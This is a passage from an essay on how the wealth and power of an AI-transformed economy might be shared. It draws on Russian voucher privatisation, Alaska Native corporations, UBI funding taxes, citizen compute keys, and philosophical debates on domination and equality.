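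Most shares never reached these auctions. Each company's workers and managers could choose from three sets of benefits. In 78% of companies, they chose to buy 51% of the shares, with voting rights, at a very low price. In another 21%, workers chose a plan that included 25% of the shares for free but without voting rights. An adviser to the programme estimates in The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010) that managers of big companies took about a fifth of the shares and employees about 40%, while the public auctions distributed 22%.

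The reformers had to make these concessions because managers and workers already controlled the companies and had powerful allies in parliament, so they could have blocked the whole programme. Most of the wealth went to groups with leverage, and the general public got the rest.

A voucher sold for less than $10 at the time. Auction prices in early 1993 implied that all of Russian industry was worth $5–10 billion, about as much as one large American company. Prices were rising quickly and many families were short of money, so selling the voucher often made sense. In a later book with the same title, Boycko and colleagues report that 40 million Russians owned company shares when the programme ended in July 1994, but many of them owned very little.

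Managers increased their holdings by buying shares cheaply from employees and at auctions. The managers of one Moscow hotel disguised its name before the auction, apparently to put off other bidders, but this didn't work. Some companies later issued large numbers of new shares to insiders, which left existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate programme. In 1995 the government borrowed from banks and offered them shares in oil and metals companies as security. It did not repay the loans, so the lenders could keep or sell the shares. A company linked to the bank Menatep won 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million, in an auction that Menatep helped to run. Within two years, investors valued Yukos at several billion dollars.

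### Would a ban on selling have helped?

A ban on voucher sales would have stopped Russians from selling their vouchers for the price of a few meals, but managers could still have issued new shares or withheld dividends. The ban also would not have protected the Yukos shares that the government gave up in 1995, because the public never had a claim to them.

Ukraine banned people from transferring their privatisation vouchers. In *Ownership Concentration and Performance in Ukraine's Privatized Enterprises*, Pivovarsky (2003) studied 376 medium and large companies and found that the method of privatisation still affected who owned them years later. Ownership generally stayed more spread out where insiders and ordinary citizens had received the shares. But small shareholders had little legal protection, and companies without large private owners performed worse. An increase in the ten largest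 private owners' combined stake from 15% to 43% was associated with a rise in revenue per worker equal to more than 30% of the average.

Ukraine's ban covered the vouchers but not the shares people bought with them, so this is an imperfect test. It still suggests a problem for universal basic capital (UBC). If nobody may build up a large stake, no shareholder has much reason to watch the managers. The World Bank's evaluation group similarly concluded in a retrospective that companies with a few large owners did far better than those with many small ones.

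A ban on selling shares has worked better in Alaska, where Native people own corporations that Congress created in 1971 to settle their land claims. The corporations received $962.5 million and 44 million acres (Blair 2016, *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*). People who lived in a village generally got 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village one. The shares carry votes and dividends. Shareholders can leave them to heirs or give them to close relatives, but can't sell them or borrow against them, and creditors can't take them.

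The ban on selling shares was supposed to end after 20 years. In amendments that became law in 1988, the U.S. Congress extended it for each corporation until that corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Papers at the Reagan Library record the objection that the original settlement had promised people the right to sell their shares at a fair price from 1991. But Blair wrote in 2016 that no corporation's shareholders had chosen to end the ban.

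The shares have produced benefits. According to ANCSA Regional Association's *2009 2012 ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019), the regional corporations committed an average of 62.4% of their net income to dividends, scholarships, and social and cultural programmes. With average revenue of $8.6 billion and a profit margin of 4%, that would be roughly $215 million a year. The association represents the corporations, so it has a reason to show them in a good light.

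The corporations have had problems too. Large ones can struggle to get enough shareholders to vote, and many offer door prizes to those who take part. Children born after the settlement got shares only by inheritance or gift, though by 2016 six regional corporations had voted to issue new shares to younger people. A thirteenth corporation, for Alaska Natives living outside Alaska, received money but no land. It had been insolvent since 2007, according to GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations*, and the state dissolved it in 2013. A ban on selling shares doesn't protect people if the company fails, so an AI scheme would be safer if everyone owned a little of many companies.

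A ban also has to cover borrowing. If Ana could promise her next 20 payments to a lender in return for $50,000 today, she would lose the income just as if she had sold a share. Trammell and Ho suggest that governments might limit borrowing against a UBI, just as Americans cannot borrow against future Social Security payments.

### Which taxes would keep raising money?

Even a payment that nobody can legally cancel will shrink if the tax that funds it stops raising money. Growiec and colleagues compare ways of funding a UBI, using their model of an economy where AI can do all essential work.

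| Source of money for a UBI | Effect on income inequality | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Reduces it | Owners of this capital receive nearly all income |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Reduces it | Works like a capital tax, but companies pay before they build, so it is harder to evade |
| Tax on land or energy | Probably reduces it, but less reliably | Land can't move abroad, but natural resources earn under 5% of income today |
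| Tax on consumption | Reduces it less | The tax misses resources that AI uses for other purposes |
| Tax on AI services, such as a token tax | Almost none in the long run | AI software's share of income shrinks towards zero |

If AI software earns 20% of national income and the government taxes this at 30%, the tax raises 6% of national income. If software's share later falls to 1%, the same tax raises only 0.3%. A token tax could therefore be useful for some years and then leave a UBI underfunded.

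Growiec and colleagues also point out that a UBI set at a fixed amount of money would become irrelevant in a growing economy unless the government kept raising it. With UBC, people's income would grow along with the capital they owned. UBC is the only policy in their comparison that spreads ownership as well as income. They conclude that UBC and a UBI funded by capital taxes are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

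But their model compares how the policies would affect inequality if governments kept them in place. It has no rulers, voters or courts, so it cannot show which policy a government would find hardest to abolish. Russia's vouchers also spread ownership, at least at first.

### Could people own the off switch?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes giving people something to withhold once their labour is worth little. The government would tie part of the country's computing power to a unique digital key for each citizen, and only that citizen could activate their part or lease it out. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to workers' power to withhold their labour, and warn that wealth-sharing alone may not last if a government later decides to keep the money.

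Suppose citizens' keys control half of a country's computing power. If a fifth of citizens refused to lease theirs, the country would lose 10% of that power. Companies would notice, but each person who refused would lose income, while those who kept leasing could charge more because of the shortage. People would need something like a union to hold out together.

Companies can also build more computers, whereas they could not quickly create more adult workers. If they doubled the half they controlled, citizens' share of the total would fall to a third, and the same strike would remove less than 7%. To prevent this, the law would have to give citizens a share of every new data centre and require their outdated chips to be replaced. Most people would probably lease their share through a large broker, which might end up making the decisions for them.

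Trammell and Ho take the idea further by imagining machines that citizens could direct, shut down or even destroy. They admit this may sound "cartoonish" and present it as an extreme case to show what direct control over capital might mean.

A threat to destroy an asset would often be empty. Suppose Ana owns a machine that earns her $10,000 a year, and the government starts taking $4,000 of it. If she destroys the machine, she loses the $6,000 a year she still receives. If she switches it off for a month, she loses $500 and the government loses about $333. Many people could afford to do that together, so a temporary shutdown would be a more believable threat.

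Trammell and Ho call the risks of putting destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure "immense" if done badly. Hackers or a hostile government could steal thousands of switches and shut down power stations. An angry owner might stop a machine that a hospital needed. Rules could exclude essential services, impose a delay, or require a million people to act together, but whoever ran the system could then use these rules to block a strike.

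Trammell and Ho note that a government could probably install the switches more cheaply than millions of small owners could. But the switches are partly meant to protect people from the government, which could keep a secret way around them. The same problem applies to compute keys. People would need independent experts who could inspect the machines and freely publish what they found.

### Why legislate early?

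These protections would be easier to win while people still have votes that count, work that employers need, and police who might refuse to fire on them. Trammell and Ho suggest acting before the range of politically feasible options begins to shrink. This follows from the commitment problem, because people with temporary leverage should ask for something they can keep after the leverage is gone.

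After oil was discovered in Alaska in the late 1960s, companies wanted to build a pipeline across the state, which made it urgent to settle long-unresolved land claims. Under the settlement, Alaska Natives received land and voting shares before the pipeline was built. If they had accepted only a yearly grant, they would have had much less to bargain with once the oil was flowing.

Some writers want governments to prepare for AI in a similar way. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes passing a tax on company shares now but having it take effect only if an index of job disruption rises far enough. *The Missing Institution* (Yelizarova) argues for planning a global dividend system, which would matter most to people in countries without a large AI company.

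A tax that may never start should meet less resistance than one that starts immediately. But legislators could repeal it just before the index reached the trigger, when companies would have the most to lose and possibly much more money for lobbying. Whoever calculated the index could also delay the payments by changing how it counted lost jobs.

Acting early also risks making a bad design permanent. The Russian reformers moved fast because they thought delay would stop privatisation altogether. They may have been right, but the deal they could get in 1992 was very generous to managers. A country that wrote a tax on AI tokens into its constitution today might find in 20 years that the tax raised almost nothing. It would be safer to guarantee the public's share of national income and let legislators change the taxes that pay for it.

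### Can a payment be safe if a few people keep control?

People who want to keep control of AI have a reason to share its wealth in the ways that are easiest to take back. A cash payment leaves every decision with them. Voting shares and compute keys are harder to take back because recipients can use them to pressure the payer. But recipients could also use them to demand a safer product or a different government, so a payment that is hard to take back can easily become a way of sharing power.

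The strongest objection is that courts can protect a payment without giving the recipients any other power. After Argentina stopped paying its foreign debts in 2001, a group of investment funds refused to accept less than they were owed. An American judge barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid these funds. Argentina defaulted again in 2014, but settled two years later and paid investors who had held out about $9.3 billion. The funds had no votes in Argentina, but they won because it wanted to borrow abroad again and its payments passed through New York. Winning took them about 15 years and a lot of money in legal fees.

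Foreign governments have also protected much poorer people. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations Security Council made Iraq pay compensation from its oil revenue. By the last payment in 2022, about 1.5 million people, companies and other claimants had received $52.4 billion. Hardly any of them could vote in Iraq. But Iraq had lost a war, and for years the UN controlled the money from its oil exports.

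An outside guarantor can lose its leverage when the payer stops needing it, as happened in Chad. In return for the World Bank's help with an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved most of its oil revenue for purposes such as health, education and a fund for future generations. The money went through an account in London. Once the oil was flowing, Chad changed the law to abolish the fund and spend more on security. The World Bank suspended its loans, but by then Chad had plenty of oil money. In 2008 it repaid the bank early, and the arrangement ended.

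A guarantor therefore needs some leverage of its own. A country that led the world in AI might need foreign chips or customers, which would give other governments a way to enforce a promise to Ana. But those governments might trade away her payments for something they wanted more, such as access to the leading country's models.

The trade-off is less severe in a country with strong courts. A government could let Anthropic's founders keep control of the company, with 50.1% of the general vote, and still force it to pay the public 5% of its profits every year. This could work for as long as the government was stronger than the company and judges were independent of both.

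Payments are much harder to protect when the government itself makes them. If a ruler has a loyal automated police force and income from state-owned AI, a judge can order the ruler to pay Ana but has nobody to enforce the order. Her payment would be safe only if someone could make the ruler obey, and then the ruler would no longer have complete control.

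## If everyone were well off, would it matter who decides?

Suppose Ana and Ben live in different countries, and everyone in both has the same income, equally good health and equally long holidays. Ben and his neighbours can vote their rulers out. Ana's rulers answer to nobody, but they want what is best for her and always will. There are good reasons to doubt that such goodwill would last in reality, but assuming it does lets us ask whether anything else is wrong with Ana's country.

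Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may find nothing wrong with sharing AI wealth but not political power. Philosophers who care about freedom or equal standing do see a problem, though they disagree about what it is and how much giving people a vote would help.

### Is welfare all that matters?

The simplest defence of Ana's country is that a society is as good as its members' lives, and Ana's life goes as well as Ben's. If both claims are true, neither country is better. People who accept this argument can still prefer democracy in practice, because real rulers are often neither kind nor competent.

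The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that if being free just meant being able to do what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls this a devastating objection to that idea of freedom. The example also casts doubt on the premise about what makes a society good. The prisoner's life may have improved, but he is still in a cell, so contentment doesn't seem to be all that matters.

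A defender of the welfare view can reply that prison nearly always makes people miserable, and that our intuitions about a happy prisoner come from thinking about ordinary, unhappy ones. This is a fair reply, but to accept it we have to distrust a very strong intuition.

The premise that Ana's life goes as well as Ben's is also open to doubt. Having a say might itself be part of a good life, and Ana's rulers might not fix mistakes that Ben's rulers would have to fix.

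### Does having a say make people happier?

Switzerland's 26 cantons, which are like American states, differ in the powers they give citizens to propose laws and force referendums on new laws or spending. *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) scored these powers from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with a 1992–1994 survey in which about 6,100 residents rated their life satisfaction out of 10.

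People in cantons with stronger rights might be happier only because those cantons have better governments. Frey and Stutzer therefore compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal government but cannot vote.

| Average life satisfaction | Weaker rights | Stronger rights |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 |
| Foreign residents | 7.63 | 7.60 |

The gap between citizens and foreigners was 0.25 points wider where citizens had stronger rights. After accounting for income, health, language and other differences, Frey and Stutzer attributed about two-thirds of the benefit of stronger rights to having a say and the rest to better government.

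The estimated effect is larger than that of income. Being a citizen of the canton with the strongest political rights, rather than the one with the weakest, raised a person's chance of being completely satisfied by about 9 percentage points. Being in the highest income group instead of the lowest raised it by 6.5.

But the estimate is uncertain. Neither the raw gap nor the main adjusted result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the adjusted result was in versions that also accounted for turnout or the number of votes held. The method also assumes that better government helps foreigners as much as citizens. If citizens used referendums to favour themselves, the gap would widen for a different reason. Frey and Stutzer think this is unlikely, because national law sets most of the rules that affect foreigners.

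Later studies are less encouraging. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for language. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, so the effects of culture and voting rights are easy to confuse. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) used a 2006 survey and also found that direct democracy had no substantial effect on happiness.

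The studies also disagree about whether people value using their rights or only having them. Frey and Stutzer found that having rights mattered, but that people were no happier in cantons with higher turnout or more frequent votes. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found some evidence that using the rights made people more satisfied with how democracy works, though not with their lives.

All of these studies compare citizens who can hold more referendums with citizens who can hold fewer. All of them can already vote in elections, so the studies don't compare people in Ben's position with people in Ana's. Losing the vote altogether could hurt people much more than losing a few referendums. The Swiss evidence only weakly supports the idea that Ana would be less happy than Ben.

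### Would kind rulers notice their mistakes?

Rulers can mean well and still be wrong. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy with a free press, because journalists report hunger early and politicians who ignore it can lose their jobs. Between 1958 and 1961, Chinese officials sent their superiors greatly exaggerated harvest figures. The government took grain that villages needed, and tens of millions of people died. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, although about three million people died in Bengal in 1943 under British rule.

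Critics of Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died in food crises under elected governments. Sen's supporters can answer that these crises were much smaller, or that the democracies did not function well. But if every democracy that has a famine counts as a badly functioning one, no evidence could refute the claim.

Elections also do less about hunger that never becomes a crisis, since millions of underfed children may not make headlines the way a famine does. Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's higher ordinary death rate, compared with China's, caused as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had.

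Ana's rulers could avoid some of China's mistakes. With satellites and AI, they could measure harvests without relying on frightened officials, and because they are kind, they would send food. But they couldn't learn from satellites whether people would prefer bigger homes or longer holidays. They could run surveys, but they might believe they know better than the people who answer. Ana would then have to wait for them to realise their mistake, whereas Ben's neighbours could replace a ruler who made it.

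### Can you be free under a kind master?

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, would object to Ana's country even if its rulers never made a mistake. He argues that people are free to make a choice only if nobody else can interfere with it at will. Ana's rulers can interfere with any of her choices, so she is unfree even though they never do.

Pettit compares this to a set of open doors with a doorkeeper who can close them. You can walk through any door you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. The Romans similarly thought that a slave with a kind master was still a slave. Pettit calls this kind of dependence "domination."

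He also suggests a practical test of freedom. People should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power to interfere. A worker whose employer could fire her for her political views fails this test, even if the employer has never fired anyone.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this view makes domination impossible to escape. Ben's neighbours could band together and rob him, so he would seem to live at their mercy too. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that someone who has power over you now is different from people who might acquire it later. Ana's government already exists and knows what it can do to her, whereas Ben's neighbours would first have to form a group.

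That reply explains why Ana's position differs from Ben's, but not why the difference should bother her. If there is no chance that her rulers will turn on her, someone who worries only about risk will see no reason for concern. Pettit thinks their power is a separate reason for concern, however unlikely they are to use it.

Even in Ben's country, the state can tax and imprison people. Pettit thinks this need not be domination if citizens can leave, if the law treats everyone alike, and if the public controls the government through elections, courts and protest. Suppose Ben's government decides to build a prison near his house. He may hate the decision, but he should have good reason to see it as bad luck, because the system would have chosen the same site even if no official had anything against him. Ana's rulers would also choose a site fairly, but only because they want to.

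### How much freedom does one vote add?

Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, asks readers to imagine being a slave whose situation improves in small steps. A brutal master becomes kinder and shares things out fairly. Later he lets his slaves work wherever they like, as long as they send him three-sevenths of their wages. He then lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how much of the first slave's wages to take and which activities to forbid. They let the first slave join their discussions, then break ties, and finally vote with them. Nozick asks which step made it no longer the story of a slave.

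Your vote in the final step matters only if the other votes are exactly tied. If each of the 10,000 other voters were equally likely to vote either way, a tie would happen about once in 125 votes. If each had a 51% chance of voting yes, it would happen about once in 900. With 10 million voters at 51%, it would practically never happen.

Essential Scholars (2023) take Nozick's point to be that you are still very much unfree at the end, though freer than at the start. One objection is that many small steps can add up to a large change. Adding one pebble never seems to turn a small pile into a heap, yet heaps exist. According to *A Heap of Slavery*, this would be a good reply if Nozick's argument relied only on small steps, but the paper offers a more charitable interpretation, in which no step changes what makes slavery slavery.

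Nozick and Pettit agree that a slave with a kind master is still not free, but they disagree about whether giving him a share of control can free him. Pettit thinks it can, while Nozick describes the voters as a master with 10,000 heads. Kolodny similarly objects to Pettit that a public strong enough to control the state could dominate each citizen.

Pettit answers that voters in a well-designed democracy can't act together in any way they like. He compares them to a team of lifeguards with a few prepared responses to emergencies, unlike a town council, which can make new plans. Voters can follow set procedures to choose representatives or change the constitution, but they have no way to meet and decide what to do to Ben.

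This answer is convincing only if the constitution limits what the majority can do to individuals. Nozick's 10,000 voters face hardly any limits. They can forbid you to climb mountains, and in the story you have no courts to appeal to and no right to leave, so a single vote adds almost nothing to your freedom. Ben's own vote rarely matters either, but millions of voters together can remove a government that mistreats him, and courts can protect him from the majority.

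### Can people be equals if only some of them rule?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that equality is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another, and only partly about what they have. She imagined a "State Equality Board" that sends people compensation for bad luck, along with letters telling them they are untalented or ugly. The cheques might be generous, but the board would still be treating the recipients as inferiors. In Ana's country, she has the same income as everyone else but obeys the rulers' orders.

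People also take orders from surgeons and pilots without becoming their inferiors. Kolodny, who shares Anderson's concern with inferiority, explains why. As Pettit summarises Kolodny's view, unequal power is less objectionable when it is temporary, limited to certain situations or easy to escape. A pilot's authority ends when the plane lands, but Ana's rulers have authority over most of her life for as long as she lives there.

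Kolodny thinks officials can have this much power without being anyone's superiors. They should use it only for impersonal reasons, obey the laws they make and answer to citizens for what they do. Citizens should also have equal influence over decisions, though he leaves open whether this is always necessary. Ana's rulers could therefore meet some of his conditions without giving her a vote.

Pettit notes that it is unclear whether a constitution must force officials to meet these conditions or whether it is enough that they choose to. If choosing is enough, Ana's equal status depends on her rulers' goodwill, just as her income does.

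### Is it enough to share the income?

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that even a generous welfare state would be unjust if a few people owned most of the economy, because they would have too much influence over politics and their children would have better opportunities. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", which spreads ownership of productive assets widely and limits how much wealth people can inherit.

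O'Neill's *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* gives an example much like Ana's country. A small elite decides what the economy invests in and which jobs exist, while taxes and payments equalise everyone's income. The payments don't change who makes the decisions or who has higher status. They may make things worse if people who receive them start to see themselves as passive beneficiaries.

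O'Neill finds this part of Rawls's argument stronger than the part about opportunity. Inheritance taxes and excellent schools might give children equal chances without spreading ownership of companies.

Koppelman (2022), in *Rawls and the Market Economy*, replies that Rawls misunderstood modern capitalism. Factory owners had power over workers who needed their machines, but many promising companies today buy little equipment and spend their money on skilled staff. Koppelman thinks free markets with a much more generous welfare state would do more for mutual respect, partly because economic growth helps the poor.

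This reply is weaker in an economy run by AI, because it relies on companies needing people's skills.

Rawls's solution would require the government to keep spreading ownership, because ownership can become concentrated again, as it did after Russia's voucher programme. A government with that much control over property could use it to dominate people.

### What if people have money but no access to AI?

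In Noema, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of GovAI compare two futures. In one, people are "dependents" who live on a UBI and hope that nobody cuts it. In the other, they are "participants". Before AI transforms the economy, they get AI tools, reliable electricity and internet, and the skills to use them, so they can start businesses or pursue other goals with AI doing most of the work.

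Suppose Ana wants to build a wheelchair for the steep paths in her village. She needs an AI system to design and test it, and robots to make the parts. If she can buy these with her $10,000, income is enough. But a company might sell only finished wheelchairs, keep its best systems for itself, or refuse her access on safety grounds. She could then choose among the products on sale but couldn't make the one she wants.

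Some limits on access are reasonable, because a system that can design a wheelchair might also help someone design a weapon. Many worthwhile projects, such as raising children or playing in a band, also don't require AI. The objection matters most for people who want to build, research or organise something and would have to compete with others who have better tools.

Huang and Manning suggest that governments could treat computing power as a public utility and give everyone a basic allocation. They admit that this would require a lot of international cooperation, because countries compete for scarce computing power.

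An allocation of computing power would let people do more, but it would not necessarily give them a say in how their country is run. Ana's rulers could give her all the computing power she wants and still decide everything else. Ben could have a vote and still be outvoted by neighbours who want to keep the best AI systems out of private hands.
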